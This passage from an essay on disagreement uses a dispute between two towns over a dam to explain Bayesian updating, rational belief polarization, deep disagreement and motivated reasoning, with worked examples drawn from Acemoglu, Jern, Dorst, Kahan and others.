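The two philosophers were partly talking about different things. *Two Types of Theories* (1995) distinguishes adopting a new theory from training one's perception through long practice, and argues that Churchland's conclusions lose their importance for knowledge if he conflates the two. In *Diachronic Penetrability*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) point to old findings, neglected by philosophers, that people in some societies hardly experience the Müller-Lyer illusion. Growing up in different surroundings may therefore change how people see, even though no adult can make the illusion vanish by learning about it. That gives little reason to think that two neighbours with different theories about a dam see different numbers on a meter, though they can agree about the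 number and still disagree about what it shows. Whether their wishes could alter what they see is a separate, experimental question.

### Different likelihood ratios

Suppose a survey of the river finds that most of the dead trout are large. People downstream believe that low oxygen kills large fish first and that disease mostly kills small ones, so they think this finding is four times as probable if the dam is to blame as if disease is. People upstream believe the reverse, so they use a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The downstream odds that the dam is to blame rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 0.94, while the upstream odds fall from 1/4 to 1/16, a probability of 0.06. Both towns have accepted the survey and applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from 0.60 to 0.88.

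People who start with the same opinion can disagree after seeing the same report if they trust its source differently. Suppose two neighbours each give a claim a probability of 0.50, and then a newspaper reports that it is true. One neighbour thinks the newspaper is right 90% of the time, so her likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, and she moves to 0.90. The other thinks it is right only 40% of the time, so his ratio is 0.40/0.60 and he moves down to 0.40. His response is reasonable because a report from a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite.

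In both examples, the disagreement has moved to a new factual question. A biologist could test in a tank which trout die first when oxygen runs low, and the neighbours could check the newspaper's record. So whether people who differ over likelihoods can agree depends on whether further evidence can settle the question behind those likelihoods.

### When unlimited data leave people apart

Even an endless supply of the same kind of evidence may not bring people to agreement. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, the published version of their 2006 paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who watch the same endless sequence of signals. There are two possible states of the world, A and B, and each signal is either *a* or *b*. In the standard model, both people know how often *a* occurs in each state, so they can tell which state they are in once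 the share of *a* signals settles down.

Acemoglu and colleagues instead suppose that people are unsure how often each state produces *a*. Everyone still learns the long-run share of *a* signals, which can be called *r*. What they conclude from it is given by

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × f<sub>A</sub>(*r*) / f<sub>B</sub>(*r*),

where f<sub>A</sub>(*r*) measures how plausible the person found a share of *r*, before seeing any data, on the assumption that the state is A, and f<sub>B</sub>(*r*) does the same for B.

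This formula does not include the number of signals. Suppose the towns install a meter that records every hour whether the river holds enough oxygen for trout, and after 10,000 readings the share of bad ones has settled at 30%. Both towns accept that figure and expect it to continue. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions guarantees no more agreement than this. But either a dam or a run of hot summers might produce that figure. If people downstream think it is four times as likely with a dam as with hot summers, and people upstream think the reverse, they again end up at 0.94 and 0.06. Another 10,000 readings would not change this, because the whole record counts as a single piece of evidence about the cause.

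The paper's main result is that, for every standard model, uncertainty about the signals, however small, can take a form that makes both people almost certain that their final beliefs will differ substantially. This can happen because expecting agreement requires each person to be nearly sure that the other will learn the truth, as well as nearly sure of learning it themselves. Two people may both expect a share close to 60% in state A and still disagree sharply about how strongly the exact share that turns up favors A or B.

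Acemoglu and colleagues also identify conditions under which agreement survives:

- Agreement follows, under mild further assumptions, if each person is certain that no share of signals could come from both states. The price is a peculiar stubbornness. Someone who has ruled out every share except 60% and 20% must put a steady 40% down to chance, no matter how many readings come in.
- In their main example, agreement also survives a small uncertainty if people's probabilities fall off very fast for shares further from the one they expect, as they do in a bell curve. If the probabilities fall off more slowly, like a power of the distance, lasting disagreement can return.
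- When the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs come very close together for a long stretch, even if they later drift apart. Early on, the data carry only coarse information, which both people read in the same way. The finer information that divides them matters later.

The last condition makes the result less alarming in practice, because a real dispute may end long before the drift begins. Still, the certainty that the standard model requires is hard to defend. In one of the paper's examples, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and is then asked to promote someone with three articles in it. Two more articles would make her more inclined to approve the promotion, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, inspectors who found nuclear residue at three sites would suspect a secret weapons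 programme, but if they found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect that their instruments were faulty.

The towns could resolve their disagreement by looking for a different kind of evidence, an option the model leaves out. If the upstream town opened the gates for two summers, the hot-weather theory and the dam theory would predict different readings.

### When polarization is rational

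Belief polarization, in which two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, can result from correct reasoning, though psychologists long treated it as a clear sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when this could happen between people who agree about how the evidence depends on the facts. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob concludes that Jones is. They agree about chess, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black.

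Jern and colleagues draw such situations as networks in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. If a disease alone determines how probable each test result is, the network has one arrow, from disease to result. Two doctors who agree on those probabilities must then have the same likelihood ratio, so any result must move their beliefs in the same direction. The same holds whenever every route to the evidence passes through the claim in dispute. Polarization becomes possible when another factor can affect the evidence by a route that bypasses the claim, and the two people have different priors about that factor. In the chess game, who is playing white affects the position on the board without affecting who is the better player.

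Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, put numbers to a medical example from Jern and colleagues. A patient may have a disease, and the patient's blood sugar also affects the test. Two doctors agree on the probability of a positive result in each case:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.10 | 0.80 |

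Doctor Alice gives both the disease and high blood sugar a probability of 0.80. For her, the probability of a positive result is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74 if the patient has the disease, and 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.40 if not. Her likelihood ratio is 1.85, so a positive result raises her probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.88. Doctor Bob gives both the disease and high blood sugar a probability of 0.20. The same calculation gives him 0.26 and 0.70, a ratio of about 0.37, so a positive result lowers his probability of disease from 0.20 to about 0.08. Measuring the patient's blood sugar would move them back towards agreement.

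Such cases need not be rare. Jern and colleagues filled in three networks of this kind with random probabilities, 20,000 times in each simulation, and the two simulated people moved apart in between 5% and 12% of trials. They also found that a network allows opponents to move apart if and only if it allows them to move towards each other from opposite sides. Many researchers were therefore wrong to assume that moving closer is sensible but moving apart never is.

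Jern and colleagues used the idea to reinterpret a famous 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both grew more confident after reading the same two conflicting studies. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that executions deter crime, but only 0.20 to the claim that most experts think so. Suppose also that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, but do no better than chance when the experts are wrong, because researchers' bias interferes. If Alice is right about deterrence, the experts are probably wrong, and conflicting studies are to be expected. If she is wrong, the experts are probably right, and the studies should have agreed. The conflict therefore supports her view, and on the paper's figures her probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. An opponent who starts with the two probabilities reversed falls from 0.20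 to 0.12. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants used it.

The researchers gave 417 people a medical puzzle to test whether people follow the pattern when an experimenter controls their assumptions. Participants saw how common four invented diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then read two test results that could not both be accurate. In one version, the result that supported a participant's first diagnosis named a common disease and the other named a rare one, so the participant had reason to dismiss the second result and grow more confident. Among people who were first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% grew more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests named no particular disease. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. Priors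 shifted people's answers in the direction the theory predicts, but many people did not reason as they should under the theory.

### Different trust in the same sources

Henderson and Gebharter wanted to know whether differences in trust could produce polarization by themselves. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source ignores the truth and says "yes" with a fixed probability *a*. If a person gives a source a probability *ρ* of being reliable, a "yes" from that source has the likelihood ratio

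1 + *ρ* / (*a*(1 − *ρ*)).

This ratio is greater than 1 for anyone who trusts the source even slightly, so one report can never move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. The neighbour moved from 0.50 to 0.40 only because he thought the newspaper was less accurate than a random guess, which this model excludes.

Two conflicting reports can push people who already disagree further apart. Suppose Alice and Bob sit on a jury, and the police report points to guilt while the DNA report points to innocence. Alice puts the probability of guilt at 0.75, and trusts the police report at 0.60 and the DNA report at 0.40. Bob puts the probability of guilt at 0.25, and trusts the police report at 0.40 and the DNA report at 0.60. With *a* at 0.40, the police report multiplies Alice's odds of guilt by 4.75 and the DNA report multiplies them by about 0.47, so her probability rises to 0.87. Bob's multipliers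 are about 2.67 and 0.29, so his probability falls to 0.20.

Alice's belief in the defendant's guilt does not affect these multipliers, so in this model people who differ only in their priors about guilt always move in the same direction, however mixed the evidence. People can move apart if they trust different witnesses, even when they start out agreeing about guilt. If every combination of trust is equally likely, this kind of polarization occurs in at most a quarter of cases, however many reports there are.

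A single report can polarize people's trust in its source. If a witness says the defendant is guilty, someone who already thought so will trust the witness more, and someone who found guilt improbable will trust the witness less. The two people with conflicting sources about a coin toss came to doubt each other in a similar way.

### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that people can often foresee how their own opinions will change, which these models leave out. In the models, an observer who knows what the test will show can predict that the two doctors will move apart, but neither doctor can predict which way she herself will move. If Alice expected the result to raise her confidence on average, she should already be more confident. But when the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard in 1961, he could foresee how his opinion would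 change. He had no view on whether there is a sound distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford thought there was and most at Harvard thought there was not, so he could tell which view each choice would lead him to hold, although the choice gave him no evidence on the question.

Kevin Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, in the sense that a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. He illustrates this with a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. A coin toss has decided the matter: the string has a solution if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows that she should be certain of heads. If she finds nothing, she may wonder whether she has missed something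 obvious. Dorst supposes that she would find half of the words that exist, and compares two ways of responding:

| What happens | Probability | Confidence in a word, standard model | Confidence in a word, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

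The models differ when Haley misses a word. Dorst thinks the string may still look like a word to her, and that she should respond to this even though she cannot be sure she has noticed it. Her opinions are then at least as accurate as in the standard model, and sometimes more accurate. But her confidence in heads rises on average, and she can foresee this. Thomas, whose strings have solutions only when the coin lands *tails*, can foresee that his confidence in heads will fall.

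Dorst tested this by giving each participant four puzzles. On average, people in Haley's position were 57.7% confident in heads, while people in Thomas's position were 36.3% confident. A second group drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, and their opinions diverged much less. The experiment shows that ambiguous evidence can divide people in a predictable direction. Whether they were rational depends on the model. A defender of the standard view would say that Haley cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart, so she should give the same answer in both cases. Dorst replies that a person can be sensitive to a cue without being certain of it, just as someone can be humble without knowing it.

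After a long series of such puzzles, Haley would become nearly certain that more than half of the coins had landed heads, and she could have predicted this from the start. Each step looks worthwhile when she takes it, although at the beginning she would not have wanted to end up with her final opinions. To get this result, Dorst has to assume that she forgets each string before she sees the next. He also has to relax his standard of rationality, so that she need only expect each step to make her more accurate on the questions she has reason to care about. He thinks something similar happens in politics, where people find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against their own side, so those arguments leave them with clearer evidence than the arguments in its favour.

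### Deep disagreement

Everyone in these examples accepts the same rules of reasoning, but some disagreements arise from a clash of underlying principles. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called these deep disagreements in 1985. Duncan Pritchard traces them to commitments that have to stay fixed if people are to argue about anything else, which Ludwig Wittgenstein compared to the hinges a door turns on. Michael Lynch traces them to principles about what counts as evidence, which nobody can defend without relying on them. In Lynch's example, Abel thinks the earth is 7,000 years old because he believes a holy book overrides all other evidence about the distant past, while Cain relies on fossils.

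Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, doubts that deep disagreements form a special class. Lynch's definition of a fundamental principle would also cover the rule that only Neapolitans can judge Neapolitan pizza dough. General principles can support one another, since a person might use perception to check an inference, or consult an expert about induction. Real arguments also don't usually run in circles. Cain and Abel, for example, argue first about the age of the earth, then about how to choose a method for dating it, and then about how to choose between ways of choosing, so each step takes them to a more general question.

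Eugen Popa concludes that *all* real disagreements are deep, because argument alone never ends one. If Abel accepts Cain's premises and accepts that the conclusion follows, then he was already committed to the conclusion and had only forgotten or misunderstood something. If he rejects the premises, the two now have a second disagreement. This seems too quick, because people often fail to see what their own beliefs imply, and a good argument can change what they think by showing them, as a mathematical proof does. Popa would call that a reminder, but two people who did not agree before would still have come to agree.

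His paper is more useful on what people can do besides argue. Two guests at a party dispute whether the living room has a fireplace. One knew the previous owner and the other watched the builders at work, so they could trade reasons all evening. It would be more sensible to walk into the room and look. They need not agree on why looking is a good test, as long as both accept what they find. Arguing helps people find such a test, because they can reformulate a dispute until it depends on something they can observe together. The two towns could replace "Did the dam kill the fish?" with "Will there be more trout two years after the gates open?", and each could write down its prediction in advance.

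Popa accepts that this will not always work. The guests might disagree about whether the hole in the wall is a fireplace, and some moral, political and religious disputes may have no facts to look at. A test also helps only if the original question depends on its result. Cain and Abel cannot visit the distant past, and if Abel thinks the holy book outranks anything he sees, he has no reason to accept a test that could contradict it.

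### Does a body of evidence permit only one belief?

Philosophers disagree about whether two people with exactly the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. *Uniqueness* is the view that any body of evidence supports at most one rational response to a claim, and *permissivism* is the view that it sometimes supports several. Objective and subjective Bayesians have a similar dispute over prior probabilities.

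In 2005, Roger White defended uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude toward a claim. He argued that if the evidence allowed a juror either to believe or to disbelieve that the defendant was guilty, she might as well take a pill that gave her one belief or the other at random, which is plainly no way to find out whether the defendant did it. Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people weigh evidence by their own standards, such as how much they value a simple explanation, and regard those standards as a good guide to the truth. From her own point of view, a juror who follows her standards is therefore not choosing at random, even if she admits that someone with other standards could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

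Some permissivists hope that this also excuses beliefs that come from one's surroundings, like Cohen's. Dorst thinks it does not by itself. He proves that if a person can always be sure what the rational response to her evidence is, she cannot count on a change of opinion that she can expect in advance to improve her accuracy and her decisions. Permissivists would then need to explain how such a change differs from motivated reasoning. If permissivism is right, two neighbours may disagree without either being unreasonable, but the process that divided them may still have been a poor way to reach the truth.

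### Does known truth depend on what people care about?

Gordon Worley, who wrote the book *Fundamental Uncertainty*, goes further than the permissivists. He argues that a person needs a method of telling truth from falsehood to know whether a claim is true, but needs some truths to test whether the method works. People therefore have to start from assumptions that nobody can justify. In *The Origin of Uncertainty*, Worley says that people choose these assumptions, including their priors, because they are useful. What is useful depends on what people care about, so he concludes that truth "is grounded in care". Priors are not arbitrary on this account, because people have evolved to care about survival and reproduction. But reasonable people can still disagree about what is useful, because they care about different things.

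In his critical review, also titled *Fundamental Uncertainty*, Stanislav Krym accepts that people manage uncertainty with practical assumptions but rejects the book's conclusion. He thinks that what people care about determines where they look, and so which parts of their picture of the world are detailed, but not what is true there. He adds that there is usually so much evidence that differences between priors hardly matter, as when people toss a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads. He makes an exception for moral disagreements, which he thinks probably come from incompatible values.

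Another reviewer, writing as TAG, objects in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* that if truth means correspondence with reality rather than usefulness, it is hard to show that truth depends on what anyone cares about. TAG also thinks that uncertainty varies greatly by subject, and that people can be much surer that a method works in practice than they can be about ethics or about what underlies what they observe. Worley later wrote, in *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, that Krym had not changed his mind about anything.

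Krym's distinction between where people look and what is true there seems right. A town that lives by fishing will count fish and a town that lives by its turbines will measure power, so each will know things the other does not, but they can exchange their records. His coin example is less convincing, because repeated tosses reveal how often a coin lands heads, whereas the towns want to know what causes the bad readings. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that people can agree completely about how often something happens and still disagree about why. In such cases, the influence of people's starting assumptions may never disappear. Worley would still need to show that those assumptions come from what people care about, since they might equally come from what people have seen or whom they have learned to trust.

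## The view that interests and loyalties keep people apart

The disagreements described so far could arise between people who want only the truth. But each town on the river has adopted the theory that suits it, which suggests that what people want, or what their friends expect of them, affects what they believe about the facts.

### Directional and accuracy motives

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy motives, the wish to reach the right conclusion, from directional motives, the wish to reach a particular one. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want to be accurate use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it.

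Kunda argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because the memories are real, but she does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion had she wanted to.

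An upstream resident who wants to believe the dam is harmless needs reasons to believe it, such as two hot summers, an outbreak of disease at a fish farm or a mistake the biologist once made. If he finds none, he has to accept the unwelcome answer. Motive should therefore have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025). The review also describes research suggesting that contrary evidence can accumulate until people reach a tipping point and change their minds. Some beliefs are also proved wrong too quickly to be worth holding, such as an untalented runner's belief that she is a great athlete. The upstream resident's belief isn't tested in this way, because his electricity supply doesn't depend on whether he is right about the trout.

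Wanting to be accurate often helps people judge better. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in. But extra effort doesn't help people who lack a better method. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions were more likely than others to let irrelevant details influence them.

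### Where a motive can act

A directional motive can affect a belief at several stages:

- **Search.** People tend to choose information that agrees with what they prefer, and even clinical psychologists do so when making diagnoses. They sometimes read the other side too, if only to keep an eye on it.
- **Attention.** Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, cite an experiment in which people spent longer on political articles that matched their views, whatever the quality of the source.
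- **Evaluation.** People can vary the standard they apply. They may compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave.
- **Memory.** People remember welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the average effect is small and varies widely between studies.
- **Stopping.** People may accept a welcome report after a glance but go on examining an unwelcome one until they find a flaw.

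Hutmacher and colleagues think the evaluation stage gives the clearest evidence of motive, because the theory can explain opposite results at some of the other stages. Someone may forget an opponent's argument because it is unpleasant, or remember it to prepare a reply. Highly prejudiced people pay close attention to facts that contradict a stereotype in order to explain them away. A theory that predicts both remembering and forgetting is hard to refute unless it specifies when each should happen.

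In the odds calculation, search, attention and memory determine which reports a person counts, and evaluation determines the likelihood ratio they assign to each. Someone could therefore apply Bayes' theorem perfectly to evidence that their wishes had already selected. Some researchers think that motives influence belief only in this indirect way and cannot affect the final step from evidence to belief.

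### Motive in the odds calculation

The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models a motivated reasoner as someone who receives the real evidence and then acts as if an extra piece of evidence had arrived in favour of the conclusion they find attractive. In odds form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor.

The motive factor is above 1 if the person wants the claim to be true, below 1 if they want it to be false, and 1 if they follow Bayes' rule. It depends on how attractive the conclusion is and how much weight the person gives to that attraction (their "susceptibility").

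Suppose the towns receive a balanced series of reports. Half point to the dam, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and half point away from it, with a ratio of 1/4, so each pair leaves an unbiased reader's odds unchanged. But people downstream multiply every ratio by a motive factor of 1.5, and people upstream multiply it by 1/1.5. Downstream, a report pointing to the dam then counts as 6 and one pointing away from it as 3/8. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25 downstream and divides them by 2.25 upstream.

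| Reports received | Downstream: probability that the dam is to blame | Upstream: probability that the dam is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Both towns have read the same ten reports, which on balance pointed neither way, and both are now almost certain. Each town treated unfavourable reports as unfavourable but gave them too little weight.

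One-sided evidence can overcome a bias of this size. Suppose eight of the ten reports point to the dam and two point away from it. An unbiased reader who began at 0.20 would end above 0.99, and people upstream would still reach about 0.95. With a stronger bias that divided their odds by 2.5 at each report, people upstream would fall from 0.20 to about 0.10. The evidence multiplies their odds by about 2.3 per report on average, so a motive factor larger than that moves them away from the truth, and more reports of the same quality move them further away.

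The conclusion that motives make agreement impossible depends on the motive distorting how people read each new report, not just their starting beliefs. Thaler notes that Mayraz (2011), who also models beliefs that depend partly on what people want to be true, applies the motive to the prior instead. A motive that acts only once leaves a fixed gap in the odds, like an ordinary difference in priors, and enough good evidence will overwhelm it. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that, in its model, anyone with a directional motive has an unbiased counterpart who would hold the same beliefs after any signal.

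Motivated reasoning is also different from confirmation bias, in which people judge new evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. Dan Kahan, who taught law and psychology at Yale, points out that the two are easily confused, because people whose loyalties shape how they read evidence will usually have beliefs that match those loyalties. When an issue is new and people have no opinion to confirm, confirmation bias gives no reason to expect opposing groups to divide over the first report, but group loyalty does.

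Wanting one thing to be true can change what a person believes about related questions. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* assumes that people have directional motives about only a few core beliefs and want to be accurate about everything else, but also want their beliefs to fit together. Someone upstream may not care whether the biologist is competent, but if she wants the dam to be harmless and the biologist says it is not, doubting the biologist makes her beliefs coherent. People may therefore seem to differ in whom they trust because they want different things to be true.

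### How far wishes can pull beliefs

Several economic models treat belief as a choice with costs and benefits. In slides on wishful thinking, the economist John Leahy (2017) describes a person who gains by believing something pleasant but pays a penalty that rises with how obvious the distortion is. The best choice is to multiply the odds supported by the evidence by

e<sup>θ*g*</sup>,

where *g* is how much better one possibility is for the person than the other, and a larger θ means that distortion is cheaper. If θ*g* is 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A belief that deserved a probability of 0.50 goes up to 0.73, but one that deserved 0.01 only goes up to about 0.03. Nobody in this model becomes certain through wishing alone, because the penalty rises ever more steeply as a person tries to get rid of the last of their doubt.

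Evidence can also remove the bias altogether. *Inertial Updating* (2023) includes an example of someone who wants one of three possibilities to be true. Once the evidence rules that possibility out, the person judges between the other two exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Extreme beliefs become possible if the penalty has a different shape. Suppose the evidence gives the dam a 0.30 probability of being harmless, and the penalty for believing some other probability is the square of the difference. The penalty then grows faster as someone moves towards certainty that the dam is harmless, but never by more than 1.4 per unit of probability. Someone who gains more than 1.4 per unit from believing the dam harmless will become certain of it. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, develop a general model in which people can give zero probability to outcomes they dislike,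 and some probability to outcomes that would otherwise be impossible. As with a prior of zero, evidence can no longer move people who have ruled an outcome out.

A small bias can also have a large effect if people commit themselves to a single explanation. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, compares people who average over competing theories with people who pick whichever theory fits best. Recall the survey which found that most of the dead trout were large. Suppose someone upstream thinks the dam and disease are equally likely causes, and has two equally likely theories about which fish die first:

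| | Chance of finding mostly large fish if the dam is to blame | Chance if disease is to blame | Probability that the dam is to blame, on this theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen kills large fish first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Low oxygen kills small fish first | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The theory in the top row fits slightly better, since the survey's result had an overall chance of 0.50 under it and 0.45 under the other. A person who picks the better-fitting theory therefore blames the dam. But if he prefers disease as the answer, he gives too much weight to how well each theory fits if disease is the cause. When the motive factor for disease passes 1.2, the other theory seems to fit better and he switches to it. His probability that the dam is to blame drops suddenly from 0.77 to 0.19. With the same motive factor, a person who averages over the two theories moves only from 0.53 to 0.48.

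Qiao tested the idea with urns and coloured balls, paying participants more if a particular urn had been selected. The bonus raised stated belief in that urn by 8.4 percentage points among participants who picked one theory and by 0.5 points among those who averaged the two. Qiao classified over 60% of participants as averaging and about 17% as picking one theory. The effect should have grown as the two theories came closer to fitting equally well, but the evidence for that was not statistically significant. So the experiment supports the claim that wishes affect some reasoners much more than others, and gives weaker support to the proposed switch between theories.

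### Loyalty to a group

People do not simply believe whatever is pleasant. In experiments described in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, over 1,500 participants did not trust good news more than bad on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where almost everyone would prefer the news to be good. The results were precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one found for politics and for people's own performance. A theory of motivated reasoning therefore has to explain why some wishes distort belief and others do not.

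Kahan argues that people reason in ways that protect their standing in a group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. In *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012), he considers a barber in a rural town in South Carolina. Nothing the barber believes about the climate will noticeably change it, so being wrong does him no personal harm. But he may lose his living if he asks his customers to sign a petition for action on global warming. It therefore makes sense for him to reason in ways that keep him in agreement with his neighbours. If everyone does this, the country may fail to deal with a danger that threatens them all.

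The account predicts that people who reason well will use their skill to defend their group's position, and Kahan reports that the most scientifically literate members of the public are also the most divided over climate change. It also predicts little division when a belief does not show which side a person is on. Kahan notes that groups with different values routinely accept the best evidence on fluoride in water and radiation from mobile phones. Evidence that people stay just as divided when their group no longer cares about the answer would count against his account, as would evidence that people with strong group ties and people with weak ones interpret a new issue in the same way.

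However, the barber's customers punish him only for what he says, so he could believe the scientists and keep quiet. Some people apparently do this. Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans expected the backlash for dissent to be about 0.87 standard deviations greater than it was, and censored themselves as a result. Reminding people of their past loyalty to the group made them less worried and more willing to speak. This suggests that some apparent disagreement about facts exists only because people keep quiet, and could end quickly if they learned what others privately thought.

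### Deceiving oneself and arguing with others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people might come to believe claims they benefit from making because conscious liars can give themselves away. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others without showing signs of lying, and because it spares them the mental effort of keeping up a lie. On this account, the upstream mayor sincerely believes the dam is harmless because sincerity makes a mayor more persuasive in court.

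Critics replied that a convenient error counts as self-deception only if the person also has an accurate representation. They also questioned whether a false belief would be useful, since a person who needs courage could act more boldly without misjudging the odds. Most of the original evidence concerned how people mislead themselves, not whether this helps them fool others. The theory predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they are trying to persuade someone who is good at catching liars. It would lose most of its support if biased people turned out to be no more convincing than conscious liars, or just as biased when they had nobody to convince.

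In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating the arguments others produce. Both abilities are useful because people depend heavily on what they hear from each other and are vulnerable to misinformation. Their proposal would explain one-sided reasoning without requiring anyone to be deceived. A person arguing a case needs reasons for it and can leave the objections to the other side. One-sidedness is therefore to be expected from someone preparing to argue, even though it is a fault in someone thinking alone.

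This theory is more hopeful for the two towns. If people are lenient towards their own arguments but demanding towards other people's, they should reason badly alone and better in a discussion with opponents who want to reach the right answer, because each side would find flaws the other had missed. Evidence that discussion does not improve people's answers, or that people are as careless with opponents' arguments as with their own, would count against the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. If so, the bias need not be permanent, because people can learn to use an ability for purposes other than the one it evolved for.

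The three explanations imply different remedies for the same biased report. If Kahan is right, the towns should stop treating an opinion about trout as a test of loyalty. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) argues that correct information will not be enough while opinions about facts serve as such tests. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, the towns should rely on measurements that do not depend on anyone's sincerity, because an honest manner proves little. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests having the engineers and the fishermen argue face to face.

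### Are disputes about facts really conflicts of interest?

Motivated reasoning is often confused with a stronger claim, that many factual disputes are really conflicts of interest. On this view, the towns argue about oxygen because the upstream town can't respectably tell a public meeting that it wants the power and the other town can put up with the harm. If a perfect study settled what killed the fish, the upstream town would concede the point and then say that the hospital needs the electricity, or that fishing was dying out anyway. Zack Davis inferred from lasting disagreements that somebody involved must have a goal other than the truth, but the stronger claim adds that the dispute is really about the conflict between goals.

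Some psychological research gives this view some support. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a distinction between surface attitudes, such as opposition to a particular climate policy, and the worldviews and identities that underlie them. Giving people more information about the surface question often has limited effects, arguably because it does not change the underlying worldview or identity. An appeal to protecting God's creation may persuade a conservative to support climate policy more readily than a lecture on the limits of capitalist growth. But the same review cites studies in which people changed their beliefs when the scientific consensus was clear, so worldviews and identities do not always determine what people believe. Worldviews also differ from interests, since people can hold a worldview that costs them money.

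Neither claim implies the other. People upstream could know that the dam killed the fish and lie about it, in which case the dispute would be a disguised conflict of interest without any motivated reasoning. They could also be sincerely biased about a fact that matters to their decision. If they would want the dam closed once they accepted that it killed the fish, the factual question is real, however much their wishes have distorted their answer. Their wish to deny the damage may be strong because they could not comfortably keep the dam if they admitted it. This argument is not conclusive, since they might also deny the damage to win over a judge or avoid paying compensation.

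Kahan's example doesn't fit the stronger claim well, though it may seem to support it. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes public division over climate change as a conflict of interest, by which it means a conflict between each person's interest in agreeing with friends and everyone's shared interest in using the best science. The two political sides can be divided in this way even if they want the same climate. If beliefs about climate change stopped signaling group membership, the two sides could accept the same facts and might then agree about much of what to do.

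One way to test the stronger claim is to change what people stand to gain without changing the evidence. Suppose a neighbouring region offers the upstream town free electricity for as long as the gates are open. If its people soon decide that the dam was to blame, their interest was probably sustaining their earlier belief. The opposite test settles the fact and leaves the interests unchanged. Suppose both towns accept a study of the river. If the upstream town still refuses to open the gates and gives a new reason, the dispute has shifted as the stronger claim predicts. If the town opens them, the disagreement about the fish was delaying a decision that both towns could accept.

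## Do people see different things in the same event?

Nobody saw what killed the fish, so the two towns have to infer the cause from reports. But people also disagree about events they saw in person or on film. If wishes and loyalties affect what people see, two honest witnesses may have different evidence to share even before they interpret it.

### A football game and a protest

In November 1951 Princeton's football team beat Dartmouth's in a game so rough that Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Each college's student newspaper blamed the other's team. A week after the game, the psychologists Hastorf and Cantril surveyed students at both colleges for *They Saw a Game* (1954). Of the 161 Princeton students, 86% thought Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36% of the 163 Dartmouth students agreed, and 53% said both teams had started it.

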